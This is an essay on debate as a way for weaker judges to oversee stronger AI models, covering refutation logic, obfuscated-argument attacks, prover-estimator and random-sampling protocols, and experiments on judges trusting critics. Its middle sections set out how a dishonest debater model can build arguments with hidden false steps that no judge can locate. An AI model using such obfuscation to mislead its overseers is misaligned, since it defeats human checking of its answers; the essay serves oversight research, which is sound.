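Refuting one explanation does not prove a particular rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discusses a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. Someone who refuted the claim that the games make children aggressive might conclude that aggressive children choose violent games, but bullying or neglect could be causing both the playing and the aggression. The entry also quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who warned against accepting a hypothesis merely because it explains all the facts. Two conflicting hypotheses can often do that, and Mill thought there were probably a thousand others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

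A two-answer debate hides this problem, because the judge has to pick one of the two answers even if both are wrong. In a proposer-critic debate, the judge can reject an answer and leave the question open.

### What a series of refutations needs

Some scholars think Socrates got from refutation to truth by building up evidence over many conversations. One refutation shows only that some beliefs conflict, but after years of them Socrates has a good idea of which beliefs keep leading to contradictions and which do not. Brown favours this view in *Socratic Methods* and objects that Benson's account cuts the elenchus off from the truth. Socrates sometimes says he is seeking the truth, and if he were not, he would be hard to tell apart from Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, two brothers in another of Plato's dialogues who refute people for sport.

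In the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. He says that he does not know how the matter stands, but that nobody he has met has been able to deny this claim "without making himself ridiculous" (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3*, 1925). He challenges Callicles, or someone bolder, to refute his reasons or accept what he says.

The failure of the people Socrates questioned is evidence against their view, but its strength depends on who they were. If Socrates was a far better debater, they might have looked ridiculous while defending a true view. They would also have failed if they all shared the same mistaken premise.

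The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a theorem about when evidence of this kind is enough. As evidence accumulates, the probability of a false hypothesis will very likely approach 0, and that of a true one may approach 1. A series of debates can work this way only if somebody proposes the right answer, since no number of refutations will produce it, and if critics defeat wrong answers more often than right ones. The debates also have to be reasonably independent. A judge who misunderstands a step will misunderstand it in later debates too, so a hundred debates before that judge may provide little more evidence than one.

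The judge must also treat a defeat as evidence, not as a permanent disqualification. If critics mistakenly defeat a right answer in one debate out of ten, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten independent debates. A judge who rejects every answer that loses once will therefore eventually reject the right one. Counting wins and losses across debates avoids this, because wrong answers lose much more often than right ones.

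### Who wins when nobody has shown anything

Many debates end with neither side having shown much, and the default verdict then decides the outcome. The most familiar default is the presumption of innocence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant is guilty. The defence can offer its own account of what happened, but it can also win by refutation alone, for instance by showing that the only witness was in another town that night. It does not have to say who committed the crime. Jurors left in doubt should acquit, though mock-jury experiments have raised the question of whether they find this harder when nobody offers them another suspect.

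An acquittal does not show that the defendant is innocent. For centuries, Scottish juries could choose between "not guilty" and "not proven", and the defendant went free either way. Courts have a default because they must decide what to do with the defendant even when they cannot find out the truth.

The presumption of innocence applies the rule "reject unless proved" to the prosecution's charge. In debate with cross-examination, users trust the proposer's answer if the critic raises no objection, so the rule is "accept unless refuted". Socrates' challenge to Callicles follows that rule too. The two rules give the same verdict when one side has a conclusive argument and differ when neither side does. Suppose a proposer says that 17 × 24 + 38 is 446, gives no working, and meets no objection. A judge who accepts unless the answer is refuted will accept this correct total, but would also have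 accepted 436. A judge who rejects unless the answer is proved would reject both.

"Accept unless refuted" therefore needs a strong critic, while "reject unless proved" asks more of the proposer and will waste right answers that the proposer cannot explain. The better rule also depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If *g* is the probability of guilt, a court should convict only when

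10 × (1 − *g*) < *g*,

which means that *g* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who asks an AI system for a film recommendation could accept much weaker evidence, and someone who asks it for the dose of a dangerous drug should want stronger.

### How much a lost debate counts

A judge who knows how often critics win can work out what a lost debate is worth. Suppose a proposer's answers are right with probability 0.6, and critics win against 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 are wrong and 32 of those lose their debates. The other 60 are right, and 6 of those lose. So 38 answers lose in all, and 32 of them are wrong. The probability that an answer is wrong, given that it lost, is

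32 / 38 = 0.84.

Before the debate it was 0.4, so the judge has learned a good deal.

Suppose critics become better at persuading the judge to reject right answers, while their success against wrong ones stays the same. The judge still rejects the 32 wrong answers, but also rejects more of the right ones.

| Right answers that critics defeat | Right answers that lose, out of 60 | Wrong answers that lose, out of 40 | Probability that an answer which lost is wrong |
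|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 32 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 36 | 32 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 48 | 32 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 54 | 32 | 0.37 |

When critics defeat 60% of right answers, an answer that has lost its debate is still more likely to be right than wrong. A judge who rejected every such answer would be correct 56% of the time, while one who ignored the debates and accepted every answer would be correct 60% of the time. At 80%, critics defeat right and wrong answers equally often, so the judge learns nothing from the result. Above 80%, losing a debate is evidence that the answer is right. Critics in all four rows catch wrong answers equally well, so that rate alone can't show what a refutation proves. Experiments also have to measure how often critics defeat right answers, as some with language models have done.

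The judge can do the same calculation for answers that survive. With the original figures, 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones survive, so a surviving answer is right with probability 0.87, up from 0.6 but below the 0.91 that Blackstone's ratio requires. If the answer survives a second, independent debate, the probability rises to 0.97.

How strongly a lost debate suggests that the answer is wrong also depends on how often the proposer is right. Suppose the same critics, who beat 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, face a proposer that is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and 40 of those lose, but 95 of the 950 right answers also lose. So only 40 of the 135 losing answers are wrong, or about 30%.

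## Whether a critic can find the flaw in a false argument

A critic can refute a false answer only if it can find a flaw in it. In debate with cross-examination, the critic finds the flaw by running the agreed procedure itself. Many arguments are too long for that, and a series of debates between people showed what can happen in such cases.

In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people debate puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one. The team wanted judges who knew less physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters at first dodged questions and used vague words, so the team added rules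 that narrowed each debate to one disputed claim. But the rules still treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument so large that neither side could search it for the flaw.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). Such an argument contains a few false steps among so many true ones that neither debater can feasibly find the false ones. The critic knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it solved the problem another way, but it can honestly say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

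Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building these arguments. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a related claim *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false, but neither debater knows which. If *A* is false, step 1 is false. If *A* is true, step 2 is false, because *F* is false. The dishonest debater can then defend each step in the same way, using another claim that is equally likely to be true or false. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, and only one is false. A critic who picks a step at random will pick a true one 99.9% of the time.

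A well-known example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can easily show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. Finding the factors of RSA-2048, however, is extremely hard. A debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors can choose some number *X* and claim that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if it could reliably tell which, it could factor the number.

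If a debater who only critiques cannot locate the flaw in a false argument, the false answer wins under the rule "accept unless refuted". The critic can insist that there must be a mistake, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument of the same length. Changing the rule to "reject unless proved" would stop obfuscated arguments, but it would also defeat long honest ones. Both kinds of argument look much the same to the judge. In each case, one debater says that the risk of a mistake is small enough to trust the argument, the other says it is too large, and the few steps that the judge has time to check almost always turn out to be right.

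### Whether a rival answer would help

In a two-answer debate, the honest debater can also make an argument of their own. For RSA-2048, they could run a test that shows the number is not prime, then prove that the test is reliable. Barnes and Christiano point out that the opponent can copy the honest debater's complaint and reply that some step in this proof must be wrong, but that it is impossible to say which. They accept that the honest debater might still persuade the judge, because the proof is much easier than factoring and someone would probably have found a mistake in it.

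The honest side had no such advantage on the physics puzzles. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and the honest arguments were long too. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides' estimates for individual steps never differed by more than about four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know the subject.

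A rival answer helps the judge only if someone can check the argument for it. Otherwise, the judge has two arguments that no one can check instead of one. Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the dishonest case, and they changed the rules so that both sides had to make a case and attack the other's. Dishonest debaters could still use obfuscated arguments under the new rules.

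A critic may miss the flaw in a false argument partly because experts often know things in a way that does not match any argument a layperson could follow. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may see the answer to a new one at once. The step-by-step argument for a layperson is long and has a different structure, so the physicist's experience is little help in finding a bad step in it. An AI model that has learned shortcuts from its training data could have the same difficulty.

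The critic might instead try to show that the proposer claims to know things it does not. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a version in which the critic multiplies two primes it has chosen and tests a fresh copy of the proposer by asking whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, the critic has succeeded. But the copy may reply that it does not know, which proves nothing unless the test is as easy as the original problem. For some problems, including one based on cryptographic hash functions, realistic tests with known solutions are also too hard to create.

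### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the critic a different job. It no longer has to find the flaw. It estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the proposer has to show that an estimate is wrong. One debate goes like this:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the proposer earns a small reward if it matches its own answer.
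2. The proposer says whether the critic's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims, both separately and in combination.
4. Another random draw turns these probabilities into a yes or no for each sub-claim, and an agreed rule combines them into a result for the whole claim. The proposer gains if this result differs from the critic's earlier estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
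5. The proposer chooses one sub-claim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 for higher stakes.
6. At the end, human judgement replaces the random draw and settles the last claim.

Whatever the proposer gains, the critic loses.

Suppose the proposer falsely says that a large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, when in fact one does. The critic answers that exactly one of the 100 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each is true with probability 0.99. These estimates fit its earlier view that the number is not prime. The proposer must now bet on one range. If it says that 0.99 is too low, it gains 0.01 when the claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. On average it gains

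0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Betting the other way also earns nothing on average. The proposer can profit only if it knows something the critic has missed about where the factor is.

Suppose the number is prime, and a dishonest critic gives the same estimates. All 100 claims are true, so the proposer can safely bet that 0.99 is too low, but it gains only 0.01. If the reward in step 1 was 1/16, the critic saved more by denying that the number was prime than it loses on this bet, so the honest proposer is worse off even though it made no mistake.

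Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for honest proposers only if their arguments are stable. Suppose the critic's probabilities for the sub-claims each miss the truth by at most *ε*. The split is *ρ*-stable if the combined result is then wrong with probability at most

*ρ* × *ε*.

In the example with 100 ranges, an error of 0.01 in every estimate was enough to make the combined result certain to be wrong, so *ρ* is 100. If the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did, *ρ* is only 4. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the current authors found the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

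The guarantee has two parts. Let *d* be the number of times the debaters split a claim. An honest proposer that can answer every sub-claim, and whose splits are stable, earns on average at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the critic does. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, that is 1/256. If a proposer is right with probability *p*, there is a critic that can hold its average earnings to at most

*p*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

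where *η* is a margin that the critic can shrink by doing more computing. A proposer who is right 70% of the time can therefore earn only about 70% of what an honest one is sure of. This second part does not require stability, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting good arguments instead of accepting bad ones.

The guarantee has several limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may get any single one wrong. The critic's strategy also depends on the proposer's, so developers would have to retrain the critic each time the proposer changed. The proof shows that a suitable critic exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the proposer, but it constructs this critic using the true answers. Developers could not do that in practice, so they would have to hope that ordinary training finds a critic about as good. The critic's work also grows more than eightfold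 with every sub-claim added to a split, so each split must have few sub-claims.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it solved her original examples. She said a judge can always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty is recognising the long honest ones. This seems right, since a proof in which every step has to hold is still unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the answer, but they leave open how often that happens. Another commenter asked what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic does not. Irving replied that the critic has to know what the proposer knows. That is plausible if the two are copies of the same model, but he does not expect the protocol to work if the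 proposer is much stronger.

### Choosing a sub-claim at random

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true, and the claim must follow from these answers. If the critic can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks one sub-claim, and the proposer has to split that in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the sub-claim they have reached.

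Suppose the proposer claims that most of the 60 papers on a topic support some assumption, and says that 40 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 30 papers support the assumption, so the proposer has lied about at least 10 of the 40. The critic does not need to know which. If it picks one of the 40 at random, the chance that it picks a false one is at least

10/40 = 1/4.

If the proposer says instead that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false sub-claim would overturn the majority. A critic that checks one of the 50 papers at random might find the false sub-claim only one time in 50, and it would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the new protocol, the critic can win by objecting that the claim is too sensitive to a single sub-claim.

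Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is any set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if the proposer's answers to all of them were wrong. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. In the example with 60 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 10 of the 40 supporting papers, so a weight of 1/10 on each of the 40 is enough, and the total is 4. When 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50. Fractional block sensitivity is the same quantity as *ρ* in prover-estimator debate.

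The critic picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight. If the proposer's conclusion is false, the sub-claims it lied about must form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

The weights can differ. Suppose the claim also depends on whether a certain dataset is genuine. One lie about the dataset would be enough to reverse the conclusion, so the dataset gets a weight of 1, and the papers keep their 1/10 each. The total is now 5, so the critic asks about the dataset one time in five and about each supporting paper one time in 50. It still catches a lie with probability at least 1/5.

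### What it costs

The critic has to pick a false sub-claim in every round, so the chance of catching a false answer in a debate with *d* rounds is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64. An honest proposer with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can hold many debates about the same question and reject the answer if the proposer loses any of them. The chance that a false answer survives 300 debates is below 1%. If every claim splits into 60 sub-claims, checking the whole argument would mean checking 216,000 sub-claims.

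This calculation assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the last sub-claim. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true sub-claims at random, a single defeat would not be enough to reject an answer. The judge would have to count defeats and distinguish a defeat rate of 1% from one that may be as low as 2.5%.

The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not only on average, and because honest play is a dominant strategy. This means each side does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other side does. The critic can use the same method against every proposer, so developers would not need to retrain it whenever the proposer changed.

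Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, that is, if the only way to learn what people would decide is to ask. They treat the critic and the judge as a single checker who can see the whole argument, and they assume that its final sub-claims are all different. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, then a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whether the answer is true or false, must ask at least

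(1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*^*d*

questions. With *ρ* = 4, three rounds and 90% reliability, that is 52. If the checker asks fewer, there is always some set of final sub-claims that would reverse the answer and that the checker is too unlikely to examine. A world in which those sub-claims are false would look almost the same to the checker as one in which they are true.

Debate with cross-examination is still subject to this limit. A person answers only one question, but the critic has to work out what people would say about every step, and the bound counts that work too. A protocol could do better only by using something other than questions to a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect the inner workings of human judgement as they could a computer program's. They suggest it might help that the critic can solve the same problems as the proposer, but they do not know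 how.

The critic in this protocol claims very little. When it objects that a split is too sensitive, its objection is about the structure of the argument, and anyone can check it by calculation without knowing the subject. When it picks a sub-claim, it does not assert that the sub-claim is false. Such a pick resembles van Laar and Krabbe's pure challenge, which gives the judge no hint of what is wrong. The judge does not need one here, because random picks over enough debates will find the flaw. A critic that knows which sub-claim is false could name it and win much sooner.

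### Checking without a critic

If the critic only has to calculate some weights and make a random choice, the judge might not need a critic. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show when this is possible in *How to Avoid Debate*. They think debate relies on the doubtful assumptions that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. In their approach, a single AI system, the prover, has to convince the judge that a long procedure ends in "yes". The procedure might be checking every passage of a legal contract, with many questions that call for human judgement.

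1. The prover writes down every question that the procedure puts to human judgement, together with the answer it expects people to give. It sends the judge a short code computed from the whole list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the procedure ends in "yes" if those answers are right.
3. The judge picks some entries at random. The prover reveals them, and a person checks the answers.

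Checking a random sample of the prover's answers works if the procedure is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when at most a small fraction *ε* of the answers are wrong. If the prover's conclusion is false, more than that fraction must be wrong, and a random sample will probably include a wrong answer. The judge needs about 2/*ε* checks. If *ε* is 5%, 40 checks will miss every wrong answer at most 13% of the time, and 80 checks will do so less than 2% of the time. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of answers.

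Robustness is a stricter requirement than low fractional block sensitivity, because the judge gives every entry the same chance of being checked. In the example with 60 papers, a random check among all 60 might find a lie only one time in six, while the critic, who looks only at the 40 supporting papers, finds one at least one time in four. The difference is much larger when the conclusion also depends on the dataset. If the prover has lied only about the dataset, a random check finds the lie one time in 61, while the critic finds it one time in five. But Li and colleagues' proposer has to split its claims repeatedly in a form that suits their protocol, whereas Chen and colleagues' prover can start from any robust procedure that both sides have agreed on.

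Chen and colleagues also cover procedures that are not robust, provided that the source of the answers has the form of a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, so a judge who compares the prover's answers with the true ones at a single random point will almost certainly notice any difference. A database can be put into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement has it. Whether or not the procedure is robust, the judge needs a full description of it, so these methods do not cover tasks that people would not know how to do. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the methods in experiments.

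No such method works for every procedure, as shown in a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that Chen and colleagues cite. If the result depends on every answer being right, one wrong answer among a million can reverse it, and a judge who checks answers at random will almost never find the wrong one. Obfuscated arguments have the same problem. For such arguments, the judge still needs a critic who knows which step is wrong.

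## Whether judges check a critique or take it on trust

The proofs about debate assume that the judge checks critiques, but a judge may take them on trust instead. A judge who is told that 17 × 4 is not 58 can do the multiplication, or can just suppose that the critic had a good reason to object. Both kinds of judge reject the answer, so counting correct verdicts would not tell them apart. But the trusting judge is only as reliable as the critic, and would reject the correct answer, 68, just as readily if the critic objected to it.

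Much of the evidence on what judges do comes from experiments that use ready-made language models without training them on the debates. These experiments usually measure only how often the judge's verdict is right.

### Critiques and two-answer debates

Some early experiments gave people a critique without a debate. Elasky and colleagues recount that William Saunders and colleagues (2022) and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code. The models also described problems that did not exist. Saunders's team found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so a larger critic does not necessarily keep up with a larger proposer.

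Two-answer debates helped most when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters could show the judge short quotations that had been verified, so the judge had to decide which answer a quotation supported but not whether it was genuine. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% without help. For model judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

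Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, but it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

Assigning sides can also make the judge's work too easy, because a judge who sees only weak arguments for the wrong answer can do well without checking anything. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which non-programmers had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The researchers dropped it after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued poorly for wrong answers to easy questions.

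Stronger debaters have since produced mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it, but hardly changed with consultancy (51% before, 49% after). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did.

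### A critic who may agree

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues published the most detailed study of proposer-critic debate so far. A strong model wrote a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the solution, said whether it agreed and gave its reasons. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version left out the critic. In two other versions, the judge saw only the solution, or the solution and the critic's opening statement.

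The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, and a puzzle answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

The score was macro-F1, which the team chose because consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept whatever they see. For right answers, F1 is

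2*A* / (2*A* + *B* + *C*),

where *A* is the number of right answers the judge accepted, *B* the number of wrong answers it accepted and *C* the number of right answers it rejected. F1 for wrong answers swaps the roles of accepting and rejecting, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 61% of a proposer's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.76 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

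| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions, which were to distrust the proposer's defence and work through a test of its own. Following them led the judge to reject good programs after consultancy, when it had heard only one side. With simpler instructions, the judge did better after consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7 points.

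The critic helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Of every 100 programs that Qwen3.5-122B wrote, about 26 were wrong. The judge accepted 16 of these after consultancy and 9 after debate, and it rejected 3 or 4 correct programs in either case. Its rejections were right about 75% of the time after consultancy and 84% after debate.

On the logic puzzles, Opus 4.5 rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones when it read the proposer's explanation than when it saw just the answer. Wrong rejections fell from 21% of all cases to 2.5%, while wrong acceptances rose from 16% to 28%. When a critic was added, wrong acceptances fell to 18.5% and wrong rejections fell below 1%.

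### What the judges did with the critique

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when two conditions were met. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer, and the judge had to treat the critique as a claim to verify. Both conditions held in the first three pairings. Neither held in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge and debate gained nothing. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not predict where debate would help.

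The team had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and record whether they had verified anything themselves, such as by tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did so.

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
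| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They tended to summarise what the two sides had said and choose between them. No human has yet checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop from 67% to 16% is too large for a few mislabelled cases to explain.

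In one programming problem, a critique helped the judge reject a faulty program, as intended. The task was to build a tree, a structure in which every node except the root hangs from one other node. A node's size counts itself and everything below it, and the sizes had to add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, which is 3 for the root and 1 for each of two nodes hanging from it. The proposer's program ruled out only totals smaller than the number of nodes, so it would try to build a three-node tree with a total of 3. When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only the program, it went through the examples in the problem statement, ticked them off in a table and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and rejected the program.

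In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right output was 1. The critic named this input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge then wrote a table of tests in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, though the program contained no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

A judge that checks the work itself can still make mistakes. In another debate, both sides correctly said that a program was sound, but Qwen3.5-35B rejected the program over a bug it had invented. The line just above the one it objected to made that bug impossible. When judges accepted wrong answers on the logic puzzles, it was nearly always because they adopted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the proposer had applied it correctly.

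### Signs of trust in the better judges

The table suggests that the three judges who benefited were checking nearly everything, but other figures make this less certain. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal split some results by whether the critic was right. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was largely "rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to verify the solution itself.

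A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. A judge that ignored the critic would score about the same in both cases if the questions were equally hard, but they probably were not, since critics tend to go wrong on harder questions. So the judge partly copied the critic and partly checked it, and these figures do not show how much it did of each.

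The scores from the May study are also evidence that judges take critiques on trust. In the three successful pairings, judges who had read a critique scored within 3 points of the critic. When judges saw only the answer, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.661 and the larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.801. When they also read the critic's opening statement, they scored 0.846 and 0.847. Judges of such different ability would be unlikely to score almost the same if each had weighed the critique independently, but they would if both mostly adopted the critic's verdict.

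A judge can work hard at checking a critique and still follow the critic. It may trace a program only on the input the critic chose, and may repeat a mistake from the critic's own trace. The judge and critic came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may also have missed the same errors.

The usual measure, the share of correct verdicts, cannot show whether judges checked a critique or trusted it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on AI oversight asks whether judges reach the right verdict and pays far less attention to whether they identify the real problem. In one of their tests, models read arguments that were right about whether a program worked but gave a faulty reason. The best model identified the fault 40% of the time, and the human baseline was 26%. Human experts often disagreed about what the fault was, so some of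 these failures may reflect unclear cases. Still, most judges seem likely to accept a critique that is right about the answer but wrong about the flaw.

### One critique was enough

The critic's opening statement gave nearly all the benefit of a debate. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 0.846 with the opening alone and 0.833 after the full debate. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure of answer, critique and verdict. On the programming problems, it used about a third of the resources of a full debate for the larger Qwen pair.

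This is encouraging for the idea that a critic can help by pointing to one flaw. But Irving and colleagues expected much of the help to come from the exchange of replies, because a reply can expose a spurious critique. The critics here made few spurious critiques, so the later speeches had little chance to expose any. When the critics did make one, a reply did not always help. One critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, declared that 7 was an illegal colour, and repeated the charge after the proposer quoted the line back to it. Another left out a step when tracing a correct program and presented the same faulty trace again after the proposer pointed out the omission.

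### How far this applies to pure refutation

The critic in these experiments could endorse a solution as well as dispute it. For the programming tasks, it was told that the debate was a collaborative review that both sides could win, and that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct. This gave it good reason to hold back objections it doubted. It disputed a right answer in only 1% to 2% of the logic debates and 3% to 11% of the programming ones. It endorsed a wrong answer more often, in 7% to 20% of debates.

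A judge can do rather well by trusting a critic that is free to agree. The larger Qwen critic objected in about 23% of debates, and 85% of the answers it disputed were wrong, so a judge could have rejected all of those answers without looking at the program and been right 85% of the time. If the critic had been required to attack every answer, the same judge would have rejected them all and been right only 26% of the time. As with Arcesilaus, the judge would then learn nothing from the mere fact of an objection and would have to examine the reasons. Good results with a critic that is free to agree don't show that judges could do this.

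A researcher commenting on the June post made a related complaint that the format was not adversarial debate but "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The researcher also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because debate makes judges accept and reject more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also improved plain accuracy, by 11 points on both logic pairings and by 8 points for the larger Qwen pair on code.

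The June post also added mathematics, which the team had left out of the May study because models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. Counting the three new pairings, debate beat consultancy in five of eight. In one of the new gains, with gpt-oss, macro-F1 was 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate. But it was 0.750 when the judge saw the answer alone, so the critic had only undone the harm from the proposer's speeches. Eight pairings, several of which reuse the same models, are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule.

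### Letting the debaters change their minds

If weak judges cannot be relied on to check, one response is to give them less to decide. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared two methods on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that two strong models had answered differently, with one of them right. In the fixed-side debates, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, both models tried to find the right answer. In each round they identified the point causing their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped once they agreed. A small model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the final answer.

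| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Fixed-side debate | 49.2% |
| Separate cases from the two models | 57.0% |
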